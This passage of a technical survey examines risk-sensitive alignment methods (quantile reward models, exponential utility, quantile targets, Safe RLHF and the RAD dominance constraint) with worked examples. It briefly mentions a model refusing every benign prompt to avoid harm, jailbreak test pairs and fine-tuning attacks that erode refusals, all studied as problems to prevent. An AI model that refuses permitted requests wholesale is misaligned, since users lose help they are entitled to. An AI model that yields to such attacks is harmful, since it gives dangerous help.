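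At $\tau = 0.05$, the loss for a rating one point below the prediction is 19 times the loss for a rating one point above it. Predicting 6 gives a total loss of 9.5, all from the single rating of -4. Predicting the mean, 5, gives 9. Predicting -4 gives the lowest total, 4.5, which is 0.5 for each of the nine ratings of 6. At $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at the median, 6.

The method works because raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss at a rate of $\tau$ for each rating above the prediction and increases it at a rate of $1 - \tau$ for each rating below. These changes cancel when a fraction $\tau$ of the ratings lie below the prediction, which is the definition of the $\tau$-quantile.

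### From ratings to a predicted range

Few datasets contain ten ratings of one answer. Dorka uses eight datasets that score answers separately for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and code readability, and rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1. Training has two stages:

1. An existing reward model, built on Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, turns each prompt and answer into a list of numerical features. It stays frozen. For each attribute, 19 linear functions of the features predict the quantiles from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%.
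2. A small gating network reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute matters for it. The combined quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level. The gating network trains on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the mean of the combined range as the score.

The first stage uses ratings on a fixed scale, so a prediction of 0.1 means that an answer is poor in itself, which comparisons between answers cannot show.

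RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. The most informative comparison is with ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number for each attribute instead of 19 quantiles. The Bradley–Terry model in the table is the frozen model from the first stage.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
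| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion parameters | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Quantile reward model, 8 billion | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |
| HelpSteer2 reward model, 340 billion | 92.2 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

The quantile model beats the Bradley–Terry model by 7.6 points overall, but ArmoRM gains 7.2 of those points without quantiles. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the attribute ratings and the gating network. Dorka suggests that the remaining 0.4 points may come from better handling of conflicting labels. On safety, the category most relevant to this report, the quantile model scores 1.1 points below ArmoRM. RewardBench uses only the mean of each predicted range, so it does not test whether the low quantiles are accurate.

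### What the spread represents

A wide predicted range suggests that people disagree about an answer, but other things can widen it too. Most answers have only one recorded score, so the regression has to learn from other answers with similar features. The predicted 5% quantile is roughly the score that 5% of such answers fell below. If the features cannot distinguish a careful medical answer from a subtly wrong one, both get a wide range, even if every doctor would agree about each of them. Labelling mistakes also widen the range. Language models rated the answers in one of the datasets, which supplies five of the 19 attributes, so the spread of those scores does not directly measure human disagreement. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same answer to future work.

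Preference pairs can also produce a range. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treat a comparison as a draw from each answer's distribution. The probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If $a$ leads by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, it wins 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, it wins 64%. Training on many pairs widens the distributions of answers whose wins and losses are hard to explain with fixed scores. The data determine these ranges only up to a common scale, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

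Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether this spread reflects conflicting standards. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Differences between the mean scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the reward model trained only on the helpfulness pairs, and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness pairs. When it trained on both, without labels to distinguish them, the figure dropped to 53%, and the spread accounted for the rest.

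Dorka's way of combining attributes can hide the same conflict. Suppose an answer is certain to score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and the gating network weights the two equally. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level, so the combined range has no spread. A mixture of the two distributions would put half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1, and its 5% quantile would be 0.1. The combined range reflects uncertainty about each attribute, but not differences between their scores.

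None of these ranges is designed to reflect gaps in what the reward model has learned. The model may predict a narrow range for an answer unlike those in its training data and be wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and adds upper and lower confidence bounds to each score. More training data should narrow those bounds, but it would not remove real disagreement among raters.

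### Training a policy on the low end

To train a policy, the predicted range has to become a single number again. Dorka uses an exponential utility,

$$U = \mathbb{E}_r\left[-e^{-\lambda r}\right],$$

and approximates it by averaging over the 19 predicted quantiles. The exponential grows quickly as $r$ falls, so low scores dominate the average, and $\lambda$ controls by how much. The answer with nine 6s and one -4 illustrates this. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it has the same utility as an answer that everyone rates 4.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is equivalent to an answer that everyone rates 0.5, although its mean is still 5. The paper does not report the value of $\lambda$ in its experiment, so it is unclear how cautious the trained policy was meant to be.

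Even perfectly accurate quantiles from 5% upwards would also miss an answer that one user in 100 found disastrous and the rest found satisfactory.

Dorka first trained the policy, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, then applied reinforcement learning with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. For each prompt, the policy writes two answers, and RLOO uses each answer's score as the baseline for the other. Dorka trained two policies this way with the same quantile reward model. One received the exponential utility as its reward, and the other received the mean of the predicted range.

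The risk-aware policy finished with higher predicted quantiles than the baseline at every plotted level from 5% to 25%, and a similar mean reward. Dorka concludes from this that the policy gives fewer extremely negative responses, but the paper does not define a threshold for such responses or count them. The finding comes from curves of predicted quantiles, with a single training run per condition.

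As in the risk-averse RLHF experiments, the reward model used in training was also used to evaluate the answers, so the rise in the low quantiles shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people would find fewer answers terrible. If the low quantiles rose while the mean stayed about the same, some higher quantiles must have fallen, so the policy moved towards answers with narrower predicted ranges. These answers might be less divisive or blander, or the reward model might be predicting too narrow a range for them.

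Even with a perfect reward model, higher quantiles would not necessarily mean fewer failures, because the quantiles describe the range of opinion about each answer, not how bad the policy's worst answers are.

The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of predicting a range from the benefit of penalising low scores more heavily, because Dorka did not train a policy with the exponential utility applied to ordinary single scores. That would discourage bad answers too. Training averages the utility over the policy's answers as well as over each predicted range, so a policy whose answers score 0.9 and 0.1 gets a lower average utility than one whose answers both score 0.5, even if the reward model predicts no spread for any of them.

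### Tests with a separate judge

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide better evidence that low quantiles identify bad answers, because they tested reward models on answers of known quality. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving harmful help, and paired a safe answer to each with a harmful one. A standard reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. One of their distributional models preferred it in 32.1% of pairs when they compared means, but in only 13.4% when they compared 1% quantiles. That model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66.2% either way, against 68.2% for the standard model. They didn't train a policy on these scores, so the result shows only that the low quantile was better than the mean at identifying harmful answers to this kind of prompt.

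Later researchers did train policies on reward distributions and used a separate judge to evaluate them. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on preference pairs to predict a normal distribution of rewards for each answer. They subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the mean and used the result to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with PPO. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then compared its answers with those of the much larger GPT-4o. The policy's best win rate was 54.7%, against 49.1% with an ordinary reward model, and it kept improving for 960 training steps instead of 640. A win rate above 50% for such a small model against GPT-4o is some reason to doubt the judge. Win rates also don't measure how bad the worst answers are.

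The uncertainty measure in this method is poorly suited to the left tail, because it can penalise a terrible answer less than an average one. Sun and colleagues measure how much an answer's predicted distribution overlaps with those of other sampled answers, since overlapping scores are easy to confuse. Suppose that all the other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with the same distribution overlaps completely, so its uncertainty is 1, and the paper's penalty weight of 10 lowers its reward to -10. An answer with a mean of -4 and the same standard deviation has an uncertainty of only 0.14, so its reward is about -5.4. The worse answer gets the higher reward because it overlaps less with the others. Real scores vary more than this, which makes the effect smaller.

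Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, instead address the reward model's errors. They trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same data and found that their scores for one answer could vary widely. Their version of PPO multiplies the penalty for straying from the reference policy by the variance of an answer's score, so the policy changes least where the scores are least reliable. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each pairing of a language model (GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B or Mistral-7B) and a scorer. They evaluated the GPT-2 policies with a separate reward model and the others with the scorer used in training.

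The average reward varied less from one variance-aware policy to the next. This lowers the risk that a training run makes the model worse, which is useful to a developer who can do only one run, but it doesn't show how bad a given policy's worst answers are. The method can even leave bad answers more likely when their scores are uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues' ideal policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$ and rescales, where $R$ is the estimated score and $\sigma^2$ its variance. With $\beta = 1$, a score of -4 with a variance of 1 gives a factor of 0.02, but the same score with a variance of 4 gives 0.37. By contrast, a wider range around the same mean always lowers the exponential utility.

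The closest test of exponential utility with human judges is DARC, which involves no policy training. Zou and colleagues use the utility to choose among a model's candidate answers, with one group of raters or scorers for the choice and a separate group of raters for the evaluation. On prompts from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the average human rating was 7.84, against 7.56 for choosing the answer with the highest estimated mean. The average over the worst tenth of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.36, and the same tail average among the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement rose from 6.10 to 7.43.

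The average rose along with the tail, so risk aversion may not be the whole explanation. When each answer has only a few noisy scores, the one with the highest estimated mean has often received high scores by chance, and its rating drops when new people judge it. Zou and colleagues show mathematically that a mean is harder to estimate when the scores are widely spread, so favouring answers with less spread can also help avoid these mistakes. A policy trained on quantiles might benefit in the same way, but testing this would require new raters to score its answers.

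## Setting a target for a chosen quantile: quantile-guided alignment

Risk levels and exponential utilities set how cautious training should be, but they do not specify what scores the finished model should achieve. A developer may prefer to specify those scores directly, for example by requiring that at most one answer in 20 score below zero. Quantile-guided alignment (QA), which Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile, for one or several rewards, and trains the policy to achieve it.

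The abstract describes QA as standard RLHF with an "augmented reward" that enforces the quantile constraints, but gives no formula. The construction below is the textbook one for such constraints. It broadly matches that description, though QA's exact penalty may differ.

### A quantile target limits how often answers fail

Let $Z$ be the score of a randomly drawn answer and $q$ the target. If the 5% quantile of $Z$ is at least $q$, then at most 5% of answers score below $q$. For any risk level,

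$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \ge q \;\Rightarrow\; P(Z < q) \le \alpha.$$

The reverse also holds whenever the share below $q$ is strictly less than $\alpha$. It can fail only when the share equals $\alpha$. For example, if exactly 5% of answers score -1 and the rest score 5, then 5% fall below 0, but the 5% quantile is -1. This case hardly matters with real scores.

Raising the 5% quantile to 0 is the same as letting no more than 5% of answers score below 0. A quantile target therefore limits how often answers fail, where failing means scoring below $q$. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same equivalence for costs, where the bad outcomes are in the upper tail.

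The next step turns the probability into an average. Give each answer a 1 if it scores below $q$ and a 0 otherwise. Five 1s and ninety-five 0s average 0.05, so the average of this yes-or-no variable is the failure frequency, and the target becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) < q\}\right] \le \alpha.$$

The rewriting is useful because RLHF methods can already optimise averages. The usual policy-gradient formula does not apply directly to a quantile, as *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out, because a quantile is not itself an average. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates* (2024) instead uses the gradient of the quantile itself. The yes-or-no variable is convenient in RLHF because the reward model scores each complete answer once, and comparing that score with $q$ takes almost no computation.

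### Turning the limit into a reward

A Lagrange multiplier converts a limit into a price. Write $\lambda \ge 0$ for the price of one failure (it has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in Dorka's exponential utility). The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\left(P(r(x,y) < q) - \alpha\right),$$

while the training algorithm looks for the price at which the limit holds. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) gives this form for probability limits in general. The term $\lambda\alpha$ does not depend on the policy, so at any given price the problem is ordinary RLHF with a new reward:

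$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) < q\}.$$

Safe RLHF does the same thing with a limit on average harm. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), its new reward is the original reward minus $\lambda$ times a graded harm score.

To set the multiplier $\lambda$, the algorithm compares the share of failures in each batch with $\alpha$. It raises $\lambda$ slightly if the share is above $\alpha$ and lowers it if the share is below. If $\lambda$ reaches zero, training is ordinary RLHF again. The batch counts are noisy. With a true failure rate of 5%, most batches of 128 answers contain two to 11 failures. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which applies multipliers to models that answer questions about images, smooths such figures with a moving average over batches.

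For limits on averages, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists, provided that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers. The KL penalty then makes the objective strictly concave, and the constraint is linear in the policy. The same argument applies to failure frequency, which is the average of a yes-or-no variable that depends only on the prompt and the answer. It does not fully apply to a neural network, because the network's weights cannot produce every distribution.

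The target can be unreachable in practice. Suppose that on 6% of prompts no available answer scores above $q$. No policy can then bring the pooled failure rate down to 5%, so the penalty for failing to clear $q$ keeps rising. On those 6% of prompts, the penalty doesn't affect the choice of answer because it applies to every answer. On all the other prompts, it grows until clearing the threshold outweighs everything else, including closeness to the reference policy.

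### A target of zero for the 5% quantile

Suppose that for a single prompt, with $\beta = 1$, 88% of the model's answers after ordinary RLHF score 5, 8% score -0.1 and 4% score -10. The 5% quantile is then -0.1. The developer wants it to be at least 0, which means cutting the share of answers that score below 0 from 12% to 5%.

The optimal policy weights each answer by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, so subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every failing answer multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Reducing the failure rate from 12% to 5% changes the odds from 12:88 to 5:95, which multiplies them by 0.386 and requires $\lambda \approx 0.95\beta$.

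| Score | Reward after the penalty | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 95% |
| -0.1 | -1.05 | 8% | 3.3% |
| -10 | -10.95 | 4% | 1.7% |

An answer that scored 0.1 would keep that score, so the gap between it and the answer at -0.1 would grow from 0.2 to 1.15, even though the reward model scored the two almost equally. Any noise in scores close to the threshold would grow too.

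The average reward rises from 3.99 to 4.58, but the KL penalty rises by 0.62, so the full RLHF objective falls by 0.03. On any prompt, penalising answers below the threshold moves probability to answers above it, so the average reward cannot fall at the exact optimum. Maintaining the average score is therefore roughly the expected result for a quantile method with one reward, and the distance from the reference policy would be more informative.

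The multiplier also shows the developer how much the objective would improve if the limit were slightly looser. With a multiplier of 0.95, relaxing the limit from 5% to 6% would improve the objective by about 0.009 points. A very high multiplier is a sign that the target is close to unattainable.

With many prompts, a single penalty on failure enforces only a pooled target. If outputs fail 2% of the time on one prompt and 22% on another, the pooled rate is again 12%. A penalty of about 1.02 lowers it to 5%, but the failure rate is then 0.7% on the easy prompt and 9.3% on the hard one, nearly twice the limit. Holding every prompt to 5% would require a separate penalty for each.

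### Severity below the threshold

The penalty is 0.95 whether an answer scores -0.1 or -10. At the exact optimum this does little harm, because both kinds of failure become rarer by the same factor. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows more generally that, among policies that reach a given average reward, the one closest to the reference policy multiplies reference probabilities by $e^{\lambda r}$. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, this changes the balance between passing and failing answers but not the proportions within each group.

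In practice, training may mostly fix near misses, since they are probably easier to fix than disasters. If it fixed all the near misses and none of the disasters, failures would drop to 4%, comfortably within the limit. The multiplier would then fall towards zero, leaving only the ordinary reward to discourage the answers that score -10, as it was already doing when they made up 4% of the total.

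A large penalty for failing can even weaken the ordinary pressure to make bad answers less bad. Many RLHF implementations rescale the rewards in a batch to a standard spread before updating the model. In a group of three answers scoring 5, -0.1 and -10, the two bad answers are 1.6 standard deviations apart. Subtracting a penalty of 100 from each bad answer reduces that gap to 0.19, so the update depends mostly on whether an answer fails and much less on how badly.

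CVaR and failure frequency rank the two routes in opposite orders. In the example, CVaR at 0.05 starts at -8.02. It rises to -3.4 if both kinds of failure become rarer together, but only to -7.98 if training fixes the near misses alone. Failure frequency favours the second route, which leaves 4% of answers failing, over the first, which leaves 5%. A CVaR objective with its threshold at 0 penalises answers in proportion to their shortfall, so it penalises the answer at -10 100 times as much as the one at -0.1. A frequency target needs less from the reward model, which only has to put each answer on the correct side of the threshold.

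*Safety as a Budget* uses a scorer to estimate the probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request, and penalises that probability directly instead of applying a threshold. If the estimates are accurate, their average is the expected frequency of harmful responses. For example, if 100 responses each have a 40% chance of being harmful, the average correctly implies about 40 harmful responses, whereas a 50% threshold would count no failures. The probability does not measure how serious the harm is.

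### Several targets at once

Wang and colleagues allow targets for several rewards. In the Lagrangian construction each target adds its own price and its own penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathbf{1}\{r_k(x,y) < q_k\}.$$

For a coding assistant, $r_1$ could score usefulness and $r_2$ security. An insecure answer incurs the penalty $\lambda_2$ even if it works perfectly. If the limits are 5% for usefulness and 1% for security, up to 6% of answers may fail at least one test. A developer who cares about the combined rate therefore has to set stricter limits or a single limit on answers that fail either test.

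A second target can also block an easy way of meeting the first. A chat model could avoid giving harmful help by refusing every prompt, so *Safety as a Budget* limits both harmful help in response to harmful prompts and refusals of benign prompts, with a separate multiplier for each limit. The earlier reassurance about the average does not hold with more than one reward, because meeting a security target can lower the usefulness score if the secure answers are less useful.

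Setting two targets for the same reward can restore some sensitivity to how bad an answer is. A developer might ask that at most 5% of answers score below 0 and at most 1% below -5. An answer at -10 then incurs both penalties, while one at -0.1 incurs only the first. Each extra threshold adds a step to the total penalty, which with many steps begins to resemble the sloping penalty of CVaR. Each threshold also adds a multiplier to tune, and the lowest thresholds are the hardest to enforce because few sampled answers fall below them.

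### What the experiments establish

Wang and colleagues tested QA on conversation and code generation. According to their abstract, it significantly improves quality at the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. The abstract does not mention effect sizes, an independent judge, or which models, reward models and quantiles were used. The claim is plausible because the construction is sound and the training optimises the targeted quantile, but the lack of figures prevents a comparison with the results for risk-averse RLHF.

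*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) describes its experiments in more detail and uses a related method, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF. It addresses the common problem that further training on a new task can erode a chat model's refusals. For each of 5,000 prompts with stored safe answers, the method measures how much the log-probability of the stored answer has dropped since before fine-tuning. The target is for this drop to exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts. A drop of 0.1 means the answer has become about 10% less likely.

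They prove that limiting the average drop does not guarantee this. If 9% of examples drop by 0.11 and the rest do not change, the average drop is below 0.01, even though almost twice the permitted share of examples drop by more than 0.1. If no drop is negative, keeping the average below 0.01 ensures that at most a tenth of the examples drop by more than 0.1. In their setting, improvements on some examples can offset losses on others, so even that guarantee does not hold.

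Comparing each example with its own starting point also removes the prompt-to-prompt offsets in reward-model scores that make a fixed threshold unreliable. But it removes the absolute standard as well. If the model gave a safe refusal only 1% of the time before training and still does afterwards, the example counts as a success.

Supervised fine-tuning requires a loss with a usable slope, but a yes-or-no variable is flat everywhere except at the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the variable with a ramp that is never below it. At their main settings, the ramp equals ten times the drop, or zero if the stored answer has become more likely, so a drop of 0.1 counts as one failure and a drop of 0.5 as five. Keeping the ramp's average at or below 0.05 guarantees the 5% limit. It also guarantees that the worst 5% of examples drop by no more than 0.1 on average, which is a CVaR limit. The trainable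 constraint is therefore stricter than the original frequency target, because it also limits the severity of failures.

They also don't use a slowly adapting multiplier. Each update begins with the ordinary fine-tuning step. If that step would push the ramp average towards or past its limit too quickly, the algorithm subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient to prevent it. Otherwise, it leaves the step unchanged. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, but small batches provide only estimates, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin.

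Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two Qwen 3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The models learned to classify film-review sentiment, sort news stories or solve school mathematics problems from 1,000 examples, half of which had been replaced with harmful requests and compliant answers. The evaluation used 700 held-out harmful prompts and three random seeds. They report that their method consistently beat the seven existing defences they tested.

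The tail in this training objective consists of stored examples, not the model's own worst answers. A stored refusal can become less likely because the model now refuses in different words, which is harmless. It can also remain nearly as likely while the model occasionally produces something dangerous that no stored example represents. Attacks that corrupt half the training data also differ greatly from the rare failures of an ordinary chat model, so these results support using frequency limits against a strong, known source of damage more than they support QA's broader claim.

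## Constraining the whole distribution of harm: stochastic dominance

A limit on how often answers fail does not stop the remaining failures from getting worse. One alternative is to require the whole distribution of harm to improve on that of the model before training. In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues applied this idea in a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). They built it on Safe RLHF, which limits average harm. Both methods score harm as a cost, so the worst answers are in the upper tail of the distribution.

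### Safe RLHF: a cap on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, began with a problem in collecting preferences. A thorough answer about how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a rater who has to pick the better of the two must weigh helpfulness against harm.

Dai and colleagues asked raters to check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The raters then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

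The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, and the harm data train a cost model. For a pair of answers, let $c_w$ be the cost of the more harmful one and $c_l$ the cost of the other. Let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer that raters labelled harmful and $-1$ for a safe one. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(c_w - c_l) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_w c_w) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_l c_l).$$

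The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero separates safe from unsafe answers, a threshold that ordinary reward scores don't have.

Ideally, the policy would maximise reward while every answer it could give had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a cap on the average:

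$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[c(x,y)\right] \le \tau.$$

They set $\tau$ to 0 in the first round of training and to -3 in the next two. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the cap, as in the construction for quantile targets.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model that follows instructions, for three rounds. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. The drop cannot be credited to the cap alone, because each round also added new ratings, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. In a narrower experiment, they replaced the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. They report that, with GPT-4 as the judge, none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

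### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

Suppose a model gives two answers, with costs of -10 and 5. The average is -2.5, which satisfies a cap of zero even though the second answer is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) gives this example and calls the problem "safety compensation". Under a cap on the average, making an already safe refusal one point safer counts as much as making a dangerous answer one point less dangerous. Once the average is below the cap, the multiplier shrinks and training puts less pressure on the harmful answers that remain.

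Peng and colleagues demonstrated this with a model whose average cost was already below the cap, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the cap did not make it safer. They then penalised only the part of each cost above zero, $\max(c, 0)$, so that making a safe answer even safer did not reduce the penalty. The number of unsafe answers fell.

Their results for Alpaca-7B show that two models can have similar average costs but different tails. A Safe RLHF model had an average cost of -12.5 and a model trained with the new penalty had -13.9, but 9.4% of the first model's answers had costs above zero, compared with 3.9% of the second's. GPT-4, judging a partly different set of prompts, rated 51% of the first model's answers safe and 72% of the second's. Dai and colleagues had apparently already released the Safe RLHF model, so the penalty may not be the only difference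 between the two.

A cap on average cost can still improve the tail in practice. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a large dataset of separate helpfulness and harm judgements, plots Alpaca-7B's costs before and after Safe RLHF, and the distribution shifts towards lower costs. However, the cap doesn't require the costs of the worst answers to fall.

A more reliable estimate of the average doesn't solve this either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), an earlier project by some of the RAD researchers, trains under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cap, then tests whether the finished model satisfies the cap with high confidence. This guards against an unlucky sample, but harmless answers can still offset harmful ones in the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's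 weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

### First-order stochastic dominance

Let $Q_\pi(u)$ be the $u$-quantile of the policy's costs and $Q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ that of the reference policy's. The policy's costs are stochastically smaller if

$$Q_\pi(u) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Equivalently, the policy's cost is no more likely than the reference policy's to exceed any given threshold. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. It lets a developer conclude that the trained model is at least as safe as the reference without deciding how much worse a cost of 9 is than a cost of 3, because the conclusion holds on any scale where higher costs are worse.

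Many pairs of models are not comparable in this way. A model that improves at every quantile except the very worst neither dominates the reference nor is dominated by it. Chittepu and colleagues therefore replace the strict condition with a sum of quantile gaps:

$$\int_0^1 \max\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u),\, 0\right) du \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

Calculating this for two equally long lists of costs means sorting both, subtracting each trained cost from the reference cost in the same position, replacing negative results with zero, and averaging. The paper sets the target $\kappa$ to 10.

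Suppose the reference policy's four answers have costs of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and the trained policy's have costs of -41, 1, 1 and 9. The gaps are 42, 0, 0 and 0, which average 10.5. This meets the target, although the only change is that one mildly harmful answer has become extremely safe. The trained costs even satisfy strict dominance, which requires that no quantile gets worse but not that the worst ones improve.

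The summed gap also ignores deterioration. If the trained costs were -41, 1, 1 and 20, the gap would still be 10.5, because the worst answer's increase from 9 to 20 counts as zero. The average cost would fall by only 7.75, so a cap that required a drop of 10 would reject this model. Any model whose average cost falls by 10 has a summed gap of at least 10, but a model with a summed gap of 10 can have a smaller fall in average cost. The unweighted RAD constraint is therefore weaker than the average cap it replaces. The two are the same only if no quantile gets worse.

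### Weights on the worst quantiles

The weighted version of RAD multiplies each gap by a weight $w(u)$ before adding them up. The weights connect the constraint to spectral risk measures, which have the form

$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(u)\, Q_C(u)\, du,$$

where $w$ is never negative, never decreases as costs get worse, and integrates to 1. Equal weights give the average cost. Putting all the weight evenly on the worst tenth gives CVaR.

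Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in the chosen risk measure, $\rho_w$, equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations. If no quantile gets worse, meeting a target of 10 lowers $\rho_w$ by at least 10. Otherwise, the guaranteed reduction shrinks by the weighted deteriorations.

The table applies five weightings to the four-cost example. The parameters are the ones the experiments used.

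| Weighting | $w(u)$ | Weight on the lowest cost | Weight on the highest cost | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1$ | 25% | 25% | 10.5 |
| Linear | $2u$ | 6% | 44% | 2.6 |
| Exponential | $3e^{3u}/(e^3 - 1)$ | 6% | 56% | 2.5 |
| Power | $3u^2$ | 2% | 58% | 0.7 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | $10$ if $u \ge 0.9$, otherwise $0$ | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The trained model misses the target under all four tail-heavy weightings, but the smooth ones only make it harder to offset bad answers with good ones. With linear weights, the model could still meet the target without improving its worst answer, by reducing its lowest cost to -159. With CVaR weights, its highest cost would have to fall from 9 to -1.

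Improvements in part of the worst tenth of answers can still offset deterioration in the rest. If nine-tenths of that tail improved by 12 points, the weighted gap would be 10.8 no matter how much the remaining tenth, the worst 1% of all answers, deteriorated.

The experiments include two more weightings. The first concentrates on the 90% quantile. It resembles the quantile targets of the previous section, but sets the target relative to the reference policy. It is not strictly a spectral risk measure, because the weight drops again beyond that quantile. The second, the Wang transform, comes from insurance mathematics, and its weight increases smoothly towards the tail.

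### From quantile gaps to a policy update

Training needs to know how a small change in the policy would affect the summed gap. RAD calculates this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible:

1. Sample answers from the trained and reference policies, score them with the cost model, and calculate the quantiles of each set.
2. Charge $\max(y - x, 0)$ for matching a trained cost $x$ with a reference cost $y$. Matching the two lists in sorted order gives the lowest total charge, which is exactly the summed gap.
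3. Add a small term that spreads each match over several reference costs, because an exact matching can change abruptly when costs change slightly. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this smoothed problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix.
4. Calculate how much the gap would grow if each trained quantile fell slightly. Add the result for that quantile, times its weight and the Lagrange multiplier, to the reward of every answer whose cost is at or below it.

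Suppose ten equally weighted quantiles are all better than the reference. The safest answer lies at or below all ten and receives the full bonus, while the worst lies at or below only the highest and receives a tenth of it. With CVaR weights, every answer outside the worst tenth receives the same bonus, so training no longer favours making safe answers safer.

The last step uses an approximation. The exact formula for how fast a quantile moves divides by the density of costs around it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave out this factor because they do not know the density. As a result, the bonus depends on an answer's rank and not on the size of its cost. A worst answer with a cost of 90 loses no more of the bonus than one with a cost of 9. This also limits offsetting, since an answer with a cost of -41 gets no more of the bonus than one with a cost of -2 at the same rank. But answers are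 sparse in the tail, so the missing factor is largest there, and leaving it out weakens the response to the worst answers.

Another difficulty is that quantiles that have become worse than the reference add nothing to the bonus, apart from the effect of smoothing. They contribute zero to the summed gap, and a slight improvement still leaves them at zero. They may still recover when training makes low-cost answers more likely. Chittepu and colleagues state that deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they report only improvements minus deteriorations, so readers cannot check this.

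RAD controls the pooled tail but may estimate it from small batches. If it kept Safe RLHF's published setting of 16 prompts per GPU, its two GPUs and two answers per prompt would produce 64 costs per batch, with only about six in the worst tenth.

### Results on BeaverTails

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B first on ordinary instructions and then with either Safe RLHF or one of seven versions of RAD. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails. The language model's average cost was about zero before either method, so they set Safe RLHF's cost cap at -10 to match RAD's target of 10.

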